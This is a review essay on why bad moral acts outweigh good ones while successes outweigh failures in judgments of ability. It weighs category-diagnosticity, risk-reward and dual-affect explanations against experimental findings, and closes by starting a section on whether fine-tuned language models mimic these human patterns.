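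A more direct test uses how we expect each kind of person to act. Let *a* be the probability that someone with the good trait acts badly, and *b* the probability that someone with the bad trait acts well. As long as good people do the good act more often than bad people do, the good act has the larger likelihood ratio when *a* is greater than *b*, and the bad act does when *b* is greater than *a*. In the invented exam, *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.60, so cheating is the more informative act. For the hard problem, *a* is 0.50 and *b* is 0.03, so success is more informative than failure.

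In the first study by Rusconi and colleagues, 48 Italian undergraduates estimated these two probabilities for 23 pairs of moderate traits. On average, *a* exceeded *b* by 5.6 percentage points for the 15 moral traits and by 4.4 points for the eight competence traits. The competence difference was not reliably different from zero.

The competence result varied widely between traits. For intelligent and stupid people the gap was 18 points, with the students thinking that intelligent people act stupidly more often than stupid people act intelligently. The gap was 4 points for efficient and inefficient people and less than 3 for competent and incompetent people, and neither was reliable. An intelligent act should therefore be more informative than a stupid one, as in the 1987 study, which also used the words "intelligent" and "stupid". But an efficient act should be about as informative as an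 inefficient one. The reversal may reflect how people think of intelligence rather than ability in general.

The moral result is harder to fit in, because it implies the opposite of a negativity effect. If honest people act dishonestly more often than dishonest people act honestly, then an honest act is the better evidence. Experiments that measured how much weight people give to good and bad acts are at least partly consistent with this. Rusconi and colleagues describe a study by Bogdan Wojciszke and colleagues in which bad acts outweighed good ones when both were extreme. Leaving the scene of an accident one had caused was an extreme bad act, and giving back extra change was an extreme good one. The effect vanished for milder acts, such as pushing to the front of a line (bad) and admitting to an examiner that one didn't know the answer (good). The category account would predict a negativity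 effect that depends on extreme acts, provided that people think honest people sometimes jump lines but hardly ever flee accidents.

A second study by Rusconi and colleagues is less informative about this than it seems. They asked 52 students for the same estimates as frequencies out of ten, and also asked how many people out of ten have each trait. They then combined the answers in a new index intended to take account of how common the acts are:

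R = |p(bad act) − p(bad act | good trait)| − |p(good act) − p(good act | bad trait)|.

The index averaged 0.10 for moral traits and −0.03 for competence traits, and the researchers took the positive figure as further evidence that people expect moral individuals to be the more flexible ones. But they calculated the overall frequency of each act from the students' other answers, and if we substitute that calculation into the formula, it reduces to

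R = |p(good act | good trait) − p(good act | bad trait)| × (share of people with the bad trait − share with the good trait).

The first part can't be negative, so the sign of R depends only on which trait the students thought was more common. They thought fewer than half of people have the good moral traits, while their estimates for competence did not differ reliably from half. R would therefore have been positive for morality even if they had thought moral people were far less flexible than immoral ones.

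The students' answers about trait frequency still matter for the frequency account because they implied that good acts make up less than half of everyday moral behavior. If people believe this, everyday bad acts don't seem rare to them, and a rule that gives more weight to uncommon acts would favor good acts over bad ones. Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues' principle requires immoral acts to seem infrequent, which is much more plausible for theft or cruelty than for slight unfairness.

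### How informative people find everyday acts

A large set of ratings lets us check some of this against ordinary behavior. In *Impression formation stimuli*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2022) compiled 160 short statements about what a person did, partly because statements in older studies, such as one about replacing a typewriter ribbon, had gone out of date. They had 400 people in the United States rate 40 statements each. Every statement received 100 ratings of how moral the act was and how competent the person seemed, both from −4 to 4, and of how informative and how believable the statement was, both from 0 to 8.

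The ratings show no obvious sign of the ability reversal. Acts that made a person seem very competent or very incompetent were more informative than acts in between, but the competent end was not more informative overall. This pattern is hard to interpret because ratings of morality accounted for 79% of the variation in ratings of competence. The acts rated lowest and highest in competence were informative for reasons other than skill. The lowest was leaving children alone in a car on a hot day to go for a drink, and the highest was turning one's home into a shelter for flood victims.

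A better comparison uses only acts that raters placed within one point of neutral on morality. Among these, 17 made the person seem competent by at least one point, and ten made the person seem incompetent by at least one point. Both groups averaged 3.68 on informativeness. The competent acts were a little more extreme on average, but the two groups still score about the same when matched more closely. Ten competent acts between 1.8 and 2.5 points from neutral on competence averaged 3.88, and the four incompetent acts in the same range averaged 3.89.

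The same ratings didn't show the negativity effect for morality, which weakens this evidence against the reversal. The 21 acts rated −3 or lower on morality had an average informativeness of 6.74, and the 20 acts rated 3 or higher had an average of 6.65. Mickelberg and colleagues asked how valuable each statement was for forming an impression of the person, without specifying a trait. Someone may find a heroic rescue and a vicious assault equally valuable for that purpose, and still judge a person who did both by the assault.

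The competent acts in the set were also about as believable as the incompetent ones, with average ratings of 6.7 and 6.5. Raters judged whether an act could happen in real life, which is only a rough guide to how rare they thought it was. Still, the similarity makes sense, since the competent acts were things like solving a newspaper crossword, beating a friend at chess or roasting a chicken. If the category account is right, successes like these shouldn't outweigh failures, because too many people can manage them.

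Extreme moral acts fit the frequency rule less well. Raters found the very immoral acts clearly harder to believe than the very moral ones (5.3 compared with 6.2), but almost equally informative. Across all 160 statements, less believable acts did tend to be more informative, which Mickelberg and colleagues connect with theories that give surprising acts more weight. But there were exceptions. Walking down a flight of stairs on one's hands was among the least believable of the morally neutral acts, but raters gave it only 2.6 for informativeness. Doing all the repair work on one's own car was much more believable, at 6.9, and also more informative, at 4.6. Winning the door prize at a town fair, which only one person at each fair can do, scored 1.9 for informativeness, about the same as spilling a coffee.

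Some of the failures suggest that raters took difficulty into account. They judged someone who couldn't fix a dripping faucet and called a plumber to be almost exactly neutral in competence. They judged someone who couldn't patch a bicycle tire and bought a new tube to be slightly competent, at 0.8. But they gave a rating of −2.1 to someone who failed a driving test for the fourth time, when most drivers have passed it. That failure had an informativeness of 4.0, about the same as memorizing three Shakespeare plays.

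## Threat and reward as a rival explanation

The explanations so far assume the observer only wants to work out what Anna and Ben are like. But people often have to deal with the person they are judging, and a cheat can hurt them in ways that a poor mathematician usually can't. Some psychologists have therefore argued that how much an act counts depends on the risk or reward it signals to the observer.

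A threat-based explanation can't rest only on the claim that bad things count for more than good ones, because it also has to explain why failures of ability are an exception. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the greater power of bad things may be a general law of psychology, perhaps reflecting innate predispositions or the demands of daily life, but such a law fits Anna's case and not Ben's.

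### Risk and reward

People tend to expect good things. In *The positive‐negative asymmetry*, the psychologist Guido Peeters (1971) suggested that this expectation may work as a hypothesis about the world, which people test by looking out for anything negative. It may also reflect a habit of approaching others in search of rewarding interactions.

The risk-and-reward model starts from the idea that people who approach others by default need to notice quickly when doing so is a mistake. Some invented payoffs show how the model could produce opposite patterns for honesty and ability. If you would gain 10 by going into business with an honest acquaintance and lose 100 with a dishonest one, the deal is worth making only when the chance that the acquaintance is dishonest is below one in eleven. If you would gain 10 by asking a clever acquaintance for help with a math problem and lose 1 by asking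 one who isn't clever, asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the acquaintance is clever is above one in eleven.

So one sign of dishonesty can justify calling off the deal, and one sign of cleverness can justify asking for help. But these payoffs affect only what you should do, not how likely the acquaintance is to be honest or clever, which is what participants in most of these experiments have to judge. The model can explain their ratings only if people apply the habits they develop in risky dealings to strangers they just read about.

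Bogdan Wojciszke's functional argument for why the payoffs differ uses a distinction that Peeters proposed in 1992 between traits that mainly benefit their owner and traits that mainly benefit others. As Baryła (2014) explains, competence directly rewards the person who has it, because whatever people do, they are better off doing it efficiently. Incompetence directly harms that person, and it harms others only if they depend on what the person does. Moral traits directly affect other people instead, since honesty benefits them and dishonesty harms them. Wojciszke and colleagues found that people's impressions of others depend much more on morality and warmth than on competence, while their self-esteem depends more on competence.

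*Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2006) similarly argues, on evolutionary grounds, that another person's intentions matter more to survival than their ability to act on them.

This explains why morality matters more than ability, but not why a success should count for more than a failure. If Ben's talent mainly affects Ben, his success and his failure should both matter little to us. The difference may arise because we can usually choose whether to rely on someone's ability. When Ben solves the hard problem, we learn of someone we could ask for help, and if he turns out to be hopeless, we can ask somebody else. We can't choose whether a thief targets us. Passengers can't replace an incompetent pilot in midair either, so on this view the ability reversal should weaken or disappear when observers depend on the person they are judging.

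### Two channels for evaluation

The dual-affect model explains the asymmetry by how people respond to good and bad things in general. In *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999) propose that people evaluate threats and rewards through separate, parallel channels and only later combine the results into a tendency to approach or withdraw.

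Part of the argument for separate positive and negative channels is that evolution would be unlikely to maintain two if one were enough. One scale from bad to good would be enough if positive feelings always fell when negative ones rose. Two channels that can each rise, fall or stay the same allow nine combinations, while a single scale allows three. For example, someone can be both strongly attracted to a new acquaintance and strongly wary of them, yet behave much like someone who feels neither.

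The two channels also respond differently. The negative one responds more steeply as stimuli become stronger, which is the model's version of the negativity effect. The positive one has a head start, called the positive offset, which Pietri, Fazio and Shook describe as a tendency to approach when the environment is relatively neutral. A simplified version of the model is

positive response = c + p × a

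negative response = n × a,

where a is the strength of the stimulus, c is the head start, and n is greater than p. The positive response is larger when a is below c/(n − p), and the negative response is larger above that point. If c = 1, p = 1 and n = 1.5, the crossover is at a = 2. At a strength of 4, the negative response wins by 6 to 5. At a strength of 1, the positive response wins by 2 to 1.5.

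These formulas produce both patterns only if we assume that honest and dishonest acts affect people strongly and clever and stupid acts affect them only mildly. Acts that concern honesty then fall above the crossover, where bad outweighs good, and acts that concern ability fall below it. This assumption is plausible because, as Wojciszke argues, other people's honesty usually affects us more directly than their cleverness does.

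The dual-affect model also predicts that the negativity effect fades when moral acts are mild. The results of Wojciszke and colleagues fit this prediction, though the category account can explain them too. The two accounts differ more clearly on ability. The category account implies that a success outweighs a failure when the task is very hard, whereas the dual-affect model implies that good outweighs bad when neither act affects the observer much, so everyday successes such as roasting a chicken should count for more than everyday failures. Mickelberg and colleagues' raters found everyday competent and incompetent acts equally informative. This doesn't support the dual-affect model, but it isn't a direct test, since the model concerns how strongly people react to an act, not how informative they find it.

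### Evidence for a steeper negative response

Ito, Larsen and colleagues (1998), in *Negative Information Weighs More Heavily on the Brain*, describe an earlier analysis that compared ratings of 212 mostly negative pictures with ratings of 258 mostly positive ones. The analysis used how arousing people found each picture as a proxy for the strength of the stimulus. Negative ratings rose more steeply with arousal than positive ratings did. Ito and colleagues found the same difference in ratings of 620 English words.

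Their first experiment tested for the bias in the brain's electrical activity. The analysis covered 25 students, who saw two negative pictures (a mutilated face and a handgun aimed at the camera) and two positive ones (a red Ferrari and people enjoying a roller coaster) among neutral pictures of things like plates and hair dryers. Earlier raters had placed both pairs 3.21 points from the neutral pictures on a nine-point scale from bad to good, and the pairs were about equally arousing.

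The negative pictures produced a larger late positive potential, a brain response that typically occurs between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds after a picture appears. Previous research had found that this response reflected people's real opinion of an item even when they misreported it as instructed. The bias therefore probably arises as people classify something as good or bad, before they choose how to respond.

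This result counts against the idea that bad things carry more weight only because they are rare, since the positive and negative pictures appeared equally often. But rarity outside the laboratory could still matter, because most people have seen many more roller coasters than guns pointed at their faces. The experiment also used only two negative pictures, both about violence or injury. It is good evidence that people react strongly to such things, but it can't show that they react less strongly to stupid acts than to clever ones.

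The negativity bias also doesn't appear everywhere. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something neutral because it appears alongside something good or bad. According to In-Mind's *Negativity Bias*, the bias doesn't seem to show up there even when all the usual conditions for it are met.

### When observers are less exposed

If people judge others by what those others could do to them, reducing the danger should change the judgment. Zheng (2023), in *When does competence matter*, found something similar for trust. The effect of a person's competence on trust depended on their character, but less so when rules or controls reduced the risk of misbehavior.

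The value of someone's ability also depends on how they are likely to use it. *When it's bad to be friendly and smart* found that people view competence as highly positive only in moral people. This makes sense if people care about consequences, since a competent swindler is more dangerous than an incompetent one.

Both results suggest that people consider threats when they decide whom to trust or what traits they would like others to have. But a sensible person would do the same even if all their beliefs about character and ability came from cue validity. You might trust a dishonest accountant more once an auditor starts checking the books, without thinking the accountant has become more honest. You might also wish a swindler were less clever while recognizing how clever the swindle was.

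The swindler example suggests a way to separate the explanations. If successes count for more because ability promises rewards, a brilliant act should be weaker evidence of intelligence when the person is likely to use that intelligence against us. According to the category account, it should be equally strong evidence for a swindler and for anyone else, unless people think swindlers perform brilliant acts for other reasons.

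### Individuals, families and clubs

Skowronski tried to separate information from affect in *Honesty and Intelligence Judgments of Individuals and Groups* (2002). Skowronski had helped develop the category account and so, like Reeder in the studies of the schema theory, had a theory to defend. In Experiment 1, people rated honest, dishonest, intelligent and unintelligent acts. The same acts could come from an individual, a family or a club. One sample rated how useful the acts were for judging whoever did them, another rated how good or bad they were, and a third rated the risk or reward they implied.

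The usefulness ratings followed the familiar pattern, with dishonest acts rated more useful than honest ones and intelligent acts more useful than unintelligent ones. But the ratings of how good or bad the acts were followed it too, with dishonest acts further from neutral than honest ones and intelligent acts further than unintelligent ones.

So these ratings can't show that the asymmetry comes from information rather than affect. Such a pattern could even produce both effects without any difference in weight. Suppose a dishonest act scores −3 and an honest one 2.5, while an intelligent act scores 2.5 and an unintelligent one −2. If an observer weights the acts equally, one honest and one dishonest act average −0.25, and one intelligent and one unintelligent act average 0.25. Both averages are close to zero, but the first is negative, as the negativity effect requires, and the second is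 positive, as the ability reversal requires. They arise because the acts aren't equally extreme, a problem that Anderson's matching of traits was meant to avoid.

People may also rate an act as worse *because* it reveals more about the person. For example, someone may find cheating especially bad because they take it as proof of a dishonest character. In that case, the category account would predict that evaluation and diagnosticity follow the same pattern.

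Skowronski's case against affect therefore rests mainly on comparing individuals with groups. People tend to expect more consistency from one person than from a club, whose members may disagree and come and go, so a dishonest act should reveal less about a club than about a person. But being cheated by a club is no less harmful than being cheated by one person, and may well be worse. If acts are less useful for judging groups than individuals, but not correspondingly less good, bad, risky or rewarding, then their usefulness can't simply be the threat or reward they carry.

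That is a reasonable argument against the view that affect explains everything. It is much weaker as an argument that affect has nothing to do with the difference between honesty and ability. Suppose the weight of an act depends on two things multiplied together:

weight = how much the act reveals about the actor × how much is at stake for the observer.

Replacing a person with a club would mainly change the first factor, while replacing a dishonest act with a stupid one could mainly change the second. An experiment could therefore find that usefulness and threat diverge for groups, even if threat fully explained why dishonest acts outweigh honest ones.

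The measures also favor the information account somewhat. Asking how useful an act is for judging someone invites people to think about evidence, whereas the threat account concerns reactions they may not notice. Because each kind of rating came from a separate sample, the experiment can't show whether the people who felt most threatened by an act also gave it the most weight. A more informative experiment would keep the act and the actor the same and change only how much the actor could affect the observer, for example by telling some participants that they will soon have to lend the actor money.

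In Experiment 2, Skowronski compared mixed behavior sets, in which one actor's acts point to opposite traits, with consistent sets, in which all the acts point to the same trait. The consistent sets help check how extreme the acts are. If an entirely dishonest set and an entirely honest one moved judgments equally far from neutral, but a mixture of the two led people to judge the actor dishonest, a difference in extremity alone would not explain the dishonest judgment well.

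Experiment 2 also compared entity theorists, who believe that traits are fixed, with incremental theorists, who believe that people can change. This comparison is less helpful for separating the explanations, because someone who thinks dishonesty is permanent should both learn more from a single theft and see the thief as a more lasting danger.

Martijn and colleagues found that even stupidity outweighs a good trait in overall impressions, which the affect accounts explain less well. If successes count for more because able people are rewarding to know, successes should outweigh failures most clearly in overall impressions. Instead, they seem to do so when people judge how able someone is, because a brilliant success is the best evidence of ability.

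## When the ability effect weakens or disappears

Researchers who have looked for the ability effect when people learn about ordinary people from everyday acts have mostly failed to find it. Skowronski and Carlston's 1987 study represented ability with one pair of traits, "intelligent" and "stupid", and combined ordinary acts with extreme ones. If people generally give successes more weight when they judge ability, they should also do so when the acts are all everyday ones, so Ben's story may not illustrate a general rule.

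### Eight neighbors, one act at a time

The most direct test is the second experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues, who repeated their study of warm and cold neighbors with competence in place of warmth. The 96 students, at Lund University in Sweden, switched to a different neighbor after reading each act, so they had to keep track of eight impressions at once. They rated competence on a slider from 0 ("very incompetent") to 100 ("very competent").

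The acts were deliberately ordinary. Always winning when friends played Trivial Pursuit counted as clearly competent, and memorizing the groceries instead of writing a list counted as fairly competent. Forgetting to bring warm clothes on a winter vacation was clearly incompetent, and getting tongue-tied in front of a new employer was fairly incompetent. Each mostly competent neighbor did two clearly competent things, three fairly competent ones, two fairly incompetent ones and three that were neither. For the mostly incompetent neighbors, the numbers of competent and incompetent acts were swapped.

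Ratings of the competent neighbors rose by 18.31 points from the first act, which was always neutral, to the tenth, while ratings of the incompetent neighbors fell by 19.79. The fall was slightly larger than the rise, the opposite of the ability reversal, but if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still appear almost half the time (p = 0.459).

A result like this means little if the experiment was too crude to detect the effect, but this one seems to have been sensitive enough. Jørgensen and colleagues gave a fairly competent act a score of 1 and a clearly competent act a score of 2, with minus signs for incompetent acts. A mostly competent neighbor therefore did 7 points' worth of competent things and 2 points' worth of incompetent ones. If each point of competence raises the slider by u, and each point of incompetence lowers it by v, then

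7u − 2v = 18.31

7v − 2u = 19.79,

which gives u ≈ 3.7 and v ≈ 3.9. Allowing for sampling error at the usual 95% level, a competent act could have counted for about 8% more than an equally incompetent one, but not much more than that. The calculation assumes that the effects of separate acts simply add up, which is a simplification. Still, people who think Ben is clever despite his failure must be giving his success far more than 8% extra weight.

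The students then predicted what each neighbor would do, such as keeping track of several assignments at once or handing one in with careless mistakes. For the competent neighbors, they rated competent acts 14.4 points more likely than incompetent ones, while for the incompetent neighbors, they rated incompetent acts 9.2 points more likely. The difference between these two gaps is in the direction of the reversal, but it narrowly misses the usual standard for a reliable difference (p = 0.054).

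As with warmth, though, the students may have thought the good acts were more likely whoever the neighbor was. Averaged over all eight neighbors, they rated competent acts 2.6 points more likely than incompetent ones. This is necessarily half the difference between the two gaps, because the two figures are the same comparison calculated in different ways. The data therefore can't show whether past success influenced the students more than past failure or whether they generally believed that people are competent. The same is true of the warmth predictions, where correcting for the 12-point average would have made the gaps equal whatever had caused the difference. To separate the explanations, the researchers would have needed predictions about neighbors the students knew nothing about.

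In a third experiment, 72 students read 17 acts by each neighbor, some related to warmth and some to competence, and rated both traits. Competence ratings rose by 9.9 points for the competent neighbors and fell by 11.8 for the incompetent ones, again not a reliable difference. Warmth ratings rose by 18.0 points for the warm neighbors and fell by 12.9 for the cold ones, a reliable difference that is the opposite of the negativity effect.

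The missing negativity effect makes the missing reversal harder to interpret. Both effects may be fragile, but the negativity effect has much more evidence behind it, so something about this method may hide both. For example, the slider started each time at the student's previous rating, which may have discouraged large changes. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the students had no such aid when they predicted future acts. However, the predictions have a problem of their own, which weakens this reply.

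### Were the acts too mild?

The reversal may have occurred because memorizing a shopping list isn't much of an achievement. Skowronski and Carlston's most extreme acts included a man murdering his grandmother and dumping her body in a river, and Jørgensen and colleagues avoided anything like that. As the calculation for easy tasks showed, a success that most people could manage shouldn't outweigh a failure. The category account can therefore accommodate the result, but it then explains much less about everyday life, where most successes are similarly easy.

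The best-known experiment on extremity is evidence against this defense in the case of ability. In the 1993 study by Wojciszke, Brycz and Borkenau, the negativity effect depended on extreme acts. But according to Jørgensen and colleagues, moderate acts in that study produced a positivity effect, in which competent acts had particular impact. The neighbors' acts were clearly moderate. If the 1993 results are a reliable guide, the warmth experiment should have found no negativity effect, which is what happened, but the competence experiment should have found a positivity effect.

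Mildness therefore explains the missing effect of cold acts well but the missing effect of competent acts poorly. A more extreme success is better evidence of ability because it is usually harder to achieve, but a more extreme failure is also better evidence of inability because it is usually a failure at something easier. Making both more extreme may then leave the balance unchanged or even favor the failure. An experiment that matches successes and failures for extremity therefore excludes pairs of a hard success and an ordinary slip, for which the category account predicts the reversal.

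This might explain why Wojciszke and colleagues found the positivity effect with moderate acts, if their moderate successes were harder to achieve than their moderate failures were to avoid. It would explain Jørgensen and colleagues' result only if the neighbors' successes were easier than the successes Wojciszke and colleagues used. Rating both sets of acts for difficulty would be a simple way to find out, but nobody seems to have done it. The neighbors' ratings also count against the dual-affect model, which predicts that good acts outweigh bad ones when neither affects the observer strongly.

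### Moderately able people

Rusconi and colleagues instead studied ordinary ability by asking what people with moderate traits would do. In their first study, the competence traits as a group showed no reliable asymmetry, although intelligence did. Abstract questions may have contributed, since "behaving inefficiently" could mean almost anything. In the third study, 88 participants, mostly students, therefore used a scale from 0 to 10 to estimate how often people do specific things.

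Participants judged, for example, how often an efficient person takes too long to finish work and how often an inefficient person respects working hours and instructions. They rated these two kinds of out-of-character competence behavior as about equally common, with a difference of −0.11 points. For morality, they thought good people act out of character more often than bad people do, by 0.28 points. They thought sincere people leave things out or cover for somebody more often than insincere people tell the truth.

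A fourth study with 221 Americans and Italians gave a different result for competence. Participants thought competent people were about 7 percentage points more likely to act incompetently than incompetent people were to act competently. The equivalent figure for morality was 3 points. The asymmetry was larger among Italians than Americans, but the difference between competence and morality was similar in both countries.

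Rusconi and colleagues then combined all four studies, with 409 participants, in a small meta-analysis. It found an asymmetry in the same direction for both domains and no reliable difference between them. This suggests that when everything involved is moderate, clever and honest acts should both be more informative than their opposites. A success would still count for more than a failure, but this pattern would no longer be specific to ability.

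The meta-analysis is too weak to support that conclusion by itself. Its printed effect size for competence is 0.43 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect in any of the four studies. The largest was 0.35, and two were slightly negative. Weighting the studies by their number of participants gives about 0.17. The p value for the comparison between the domains is printed as 0.95, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.54. The analysis also includes the second study's index, whose sign depends on how common people think the traits are rather than on how flexibly they expect people to behave.

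Most of the combined competence effect comes from the fourth study, which used the trait pairs intelligent/stupid, efficient/inefficient, and competent/incompetent. The same pairs averaged about 8 points in the first study, mostly because of the 18 points for intelligence. If the fourth study's 7 points also come mostly from intelligence, they strengthen one of the skeptic's better arguments, that the reversal concerns intelligence and not ability in general.

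### How many acts it takes

The 1986 study by Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park measured something closer to everyday caution. "Intelligent" and "honest" both took many instances to confirm and few to disconfirm, while unfavorable traits were easy to acquire and hard to lose. This suggests Ben would need a long record of clever acts to earn his reputation and could lose it after a few stupid ones.

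Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, repeated this comparison with warmth and competence traits. They found a strong negativity effect for warmth. For competence, the effect was reduced or absent, but it didn't reverse.

Yet their third study, which asked how likely people are to act out of character, did find opposite patterns for the two domains, as Rusconi and colleagues report. With largely the same traits, the pattern therefore reversed between domains when participants said how they expected people to act, but not when they said how much evidence they would need.

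The difference may come from the acts each question brings to mind. In *The Role of the Baserate Frequency of Correspondent Behavior and Trait Stereotypes*, Moore, Behrends and colleagues (2015) had people estimate how common different behaviors are. These estimates appeared to explain Rothbart and Park's results, because people expect common behavior even from those who lack the trait. Everyday clever acts are common, so it takes many of them to establish that someone is clever.

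The invented exam problems from the discussion of rarity show how much difficulty could matter. An observer who starts out undecided and wants to be at least 90% sure would need seven successes on the easy problem to conclude that a student is able, but only one failure to conclude the opposite. On the hard problem, one success would be enough to conclude that the student is able, and the opposite conclusion would take four failures. Someone who hears only the word "intelligent" has to imagine the problems. If they imagine easy ones, they will answer as Rothbart and Park's participants did, even if they also believe that a single brilliant feat is enough to show intelligence.

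### Mixed and consistent descriptions

The ability effect also depends on whether the acts conflict. Ben's story contains a success and a failure, and in the weighted-average model, their weights can be inferred only from such a mixture. If two acts both score +2, their average is 2 whether the weights are equal or 0.9 and 0.1. Skowronski's 2002 experiment included both mixed and consistent descriptions.

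In the category account, descriptions containing only successes or only failures can reveal a difference in how much the two count, but the difference fades as the descriptions get longer. In the exam example, one success on the hard problem leaves the observer much surer than one failure does. After five successes the observer is practically certain, and after five failures they are 96% sure. An experimenter who describes one person by five successes and another by five failures might therefore find almost no asymmetry and wrongly conclude that each success counted as much as each failure.

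The neighbors in Jørgensen and colleagues' study all did both competent and incompetent things, so a lack of mixed behavior can't explain why the reversal was missing there. But each neighbor did five acts of one kind and two of the other. A neighbor with one outstanding success and several ordinary failures would have been a better test, because under the ceiling argument the success should outweigh the failures even when it is outnumbered.

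### Ability, overall impressions and snap judgments

Whether the reversal appears can also depend on what participants are asked. In the first experiment in *Negativity and positivity effects in person perception and inference* (1992), Martijn and colleagues asked what traits people inferred from various acts. They found the usual pattern, in which negative acts were more informative about morality and positive acts about ability. When they asked for overall impressions in their second experiment, they found the strong negativity effects described earlier.

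People also infer traits without being asked. In *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences*, Zhang and Wang (2018) used memory mistakes to measure this. Eighty Chinese undergraduates saw 24 faces, each with a sentence about something the person had done. Later they saw faces with trait words and said whether each word had appeared with that face before. Someone who had thought "clever" while reading about a clever act would be more likely to wrongly remember seeing the word. To allow for guessing, Zhang and Wang subtracted the rate of such mistakes when the words appeared with the wrong faces.

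The scores were 0.16 for competent acts and 0.12 for incompetent ones, which is little sign of a reversal. Warm acts scored 0.18, but cold acts 0.37. An earlier experiment measured how long 40 students took to reject a trait word that hadn't appeared in the sentence they had just read. They averaged 858 milliseconds after competent acts and 877 after incompetent ones, compared with 852 after warm acts and 963 after cold ones.

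Mildness can't be the reason this time, because both the competent and the incompetent acts were extreme. The competent acts included solving an extremely difficult question in half a minute and inventing a pot that cooks automatically. One incompetent person couldn't solve a simple problem in a whole morning, and another couldn't complete any task the boss assigned. In a pilot study, participants had judged that all the sentences implied the intended traits about equally strongly.

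If successes normally count for more because they are more informative, the reversal should disappear when successes and failures are equally informative, as it did here. Cold acts still had a large effect after the same matching. Coldness may provoke an extra reaction, perhaps because it signals a threat, whereas the ability reversal may depend only on the information in the acts. Zhang and Wang didn't set out to test this, and their seven-point scale may have been too coarse to reveal small differences, since every sentence scored above 5.9.

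### Do bad impressions stick?

Siegel and colleagues matched their evidence much more tightly in their experiments with electric shocks and basketball. The 111 people who predicted basketball scores learned about the strong player and the weak one at similar rates (p = 0.566) and were, if anything, slightly less certain about the strong one.

This fits the conclusion from Zhang and Wang's sentences. People don't seem to favor good or bad performance when neither is better evidence. The result counts against any theory in which success gets extra weight simply because it is success, but not against the category account, which attributes the reversal to one kind of performance being better evidence than the other.

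Siegel and colleagues' last experiment reconciles the finding that people revise moral impressions of bad strangers more easily with the common claim that bad impressions stick. In the experiment, 364 people learned about a stranger who was at first either good or bad and then became consistently better or worse. Ratings changed by an average of 22.1 points when the stranger got worse and 11.5 when the stranger improved, the usual pattern of bad news having more impact. But ratings of the initially bad stranger changed more overall, by 19.0 points compared with 14.9 for the initially good one, and this difference was largest when behavior improved.

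The upper limit of the rating scale may explain some of this. In an earlier experiment in the series, the good stranger's rating was already about 81 out of 100, leaving less than 20 points for improvement, while the bad stranger's was about 42. But in the experiments before this one, participants' predictions, which don't depend on the rating scale, also showed that beliefs about bad strangers were more changeable.

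A bad reputation therefore seems to last mainly because ordinary good acts are weak evidence against it. If Anna could do something good that was as revealing as her cheating, people might change their minds about her quite readily. The evidence for this covers only mild wrongs, since the shocks were painful but not dangerous, and people may be less willing to change their minds about someone who committed assault or murder.

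Morality can also affect how people learn about ability. In another of the experiments, 189 participants learned about two strangers who differed in morality but were about equally good at basketball. Participants' beliefs about the less moral stranger's basketball skill were more changeable. So how much a made or missed shot counts may depend partly on whether the observer already dislikes the player, an effect that experiments on ability alone would not detect.

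### First impressions and expectations

Order may matter as well. *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating* (Li, Daunizeau and colleagues, 2026) reports two six-day experiments in which people in Britain who had worked as managers received daily information about a fictional employee and a vacation house. Each day they rated both from "very bad" to "very good". They gave extra weight to information that went against their first impression, although the researchers had expected them to discount it.

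The second experiment, with 97 participants, had the cleaner design. Participants received only good or only bad information for the first two days. The balance then shifted until, after six days, everyone had received nine good items and nine bad ones. In the model that best fitted the ratings, bad information counted roughly four times as much as good after a good start, and good information counted about two and a half times as much as bad after a bad start. In this model, people changed their ratings only when the balance of good and bad information changed.

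This implies that someone who starts well and then disappoints will be rated worse than someone who did the same things in the opposite order. Ben succeeds first and then fails, so if the same holds for judgments of ability, a researcher should find a stronger reversal by having him fail first.

Li and colleagues suggest that bad information had the stronger effect because the employee's bad acts were mostly moral ones, and that competence might show the reverse. A more likely reason is that participants gave overall ratings, where Martijn and colleagues also found that bad outweighs good. The pattern was just as strong for the house, which can't be moral or immoral, and one of the house's flaws, an inefficient design, is closer to incompetence than to dishonesty. The stronger effect of bad information is less certain than the contrast itself, because the averages reported for the direct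 comparison don't match the other figures in Li and colleagues' paper.

The theory in *Flexible Diagnosticity in Person Impression Formation* (2026), by Ziegler, McCaughey and Fiedler, leaves the most room for such variation. They argue that impressions depend strongly on how diagnostic the observed acts are. According to Li and colleagues, diagnosticity in this theory varies with the question the observer is trying to answer, such as whether a job needs assertiveness or communication skills, and with what the observer expects from the person's group.

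What the judge wants to know and what they already expect could each strengthen or remove the ability reversal. Someone hiring an inventor wants to know whether the candidate can have one excellent idea, so a single brilliant success may outweigh years of failed projects. An air traffic controller has to stay focused at all times, so for that job a single lapse may outweigh years of good work. Expectations matter because the same result can be informative about one person and not another. Beating a strong chess player is informative about a beginner but hardly about a grandmaster, whereas an elementary blunder is more surprising from the grandmaster.

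The following table lists the conditions under which the reversal should be strongest or weakest. The rows on difficulty, mixtures, order and purpose are mainly inferred from the theories or related experiments.

| Condition | Reversal more likely | Reversal weaker, absent or turned around | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | A success few people could manage, against an ordinary slip | An everyday success, or a failure at something nearly anyone can do | The category account; Jørgensen and colleagues found no reversal with everyday acts |
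| Extremity | Moderate acts | Extreme acts on both sides | Wojciszke and colleagues; Jørgensen and colleagues' results conflict with the first part |
| Trait | Intelligence | Efficiency, general competence | Rusconi and colleagues, first study |
| Informativeness | Successes reveal more than failures | Successes and failures reveal equally much | Zhang and Wang; Siegel and colleagues |
| Mixture | One person both succeeds and fails | Many acts that all point the same way | Arithmetic of the weighted-average and category models |
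| Question | How able is this person? | How good is this person overall? How many acts would it take to be sure? | Martijn and colleagues; Tausch and colleagues |
| Order | Failure first, then success | Success first, then failure | Inference from Li and colleagues, who studied overall impressions |
| Purpose | Looking for someone capable of a rare feat | Looking for someone who never slips | Inference from *Flexible Diagnosticity in Person Impression Formation* |

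## What human mimicry predicts for fine-tuned models

The human-mimicry account is the hypothesis that a fine-tuned language model generalizes from its examples along patterns of human conduct or judgment learned from text. If immoral examples and successes have extra influence on fine-tuned models, as they do on people, the likeliest source is the human writing the models learned from. The pattern should then depend on the same conditions as in people, such as how hard the tasks are and whether the acts conflict. However, the account doesn't clearly predict the ability reversal, in which successes count for more than failures.

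### The argument in five steps

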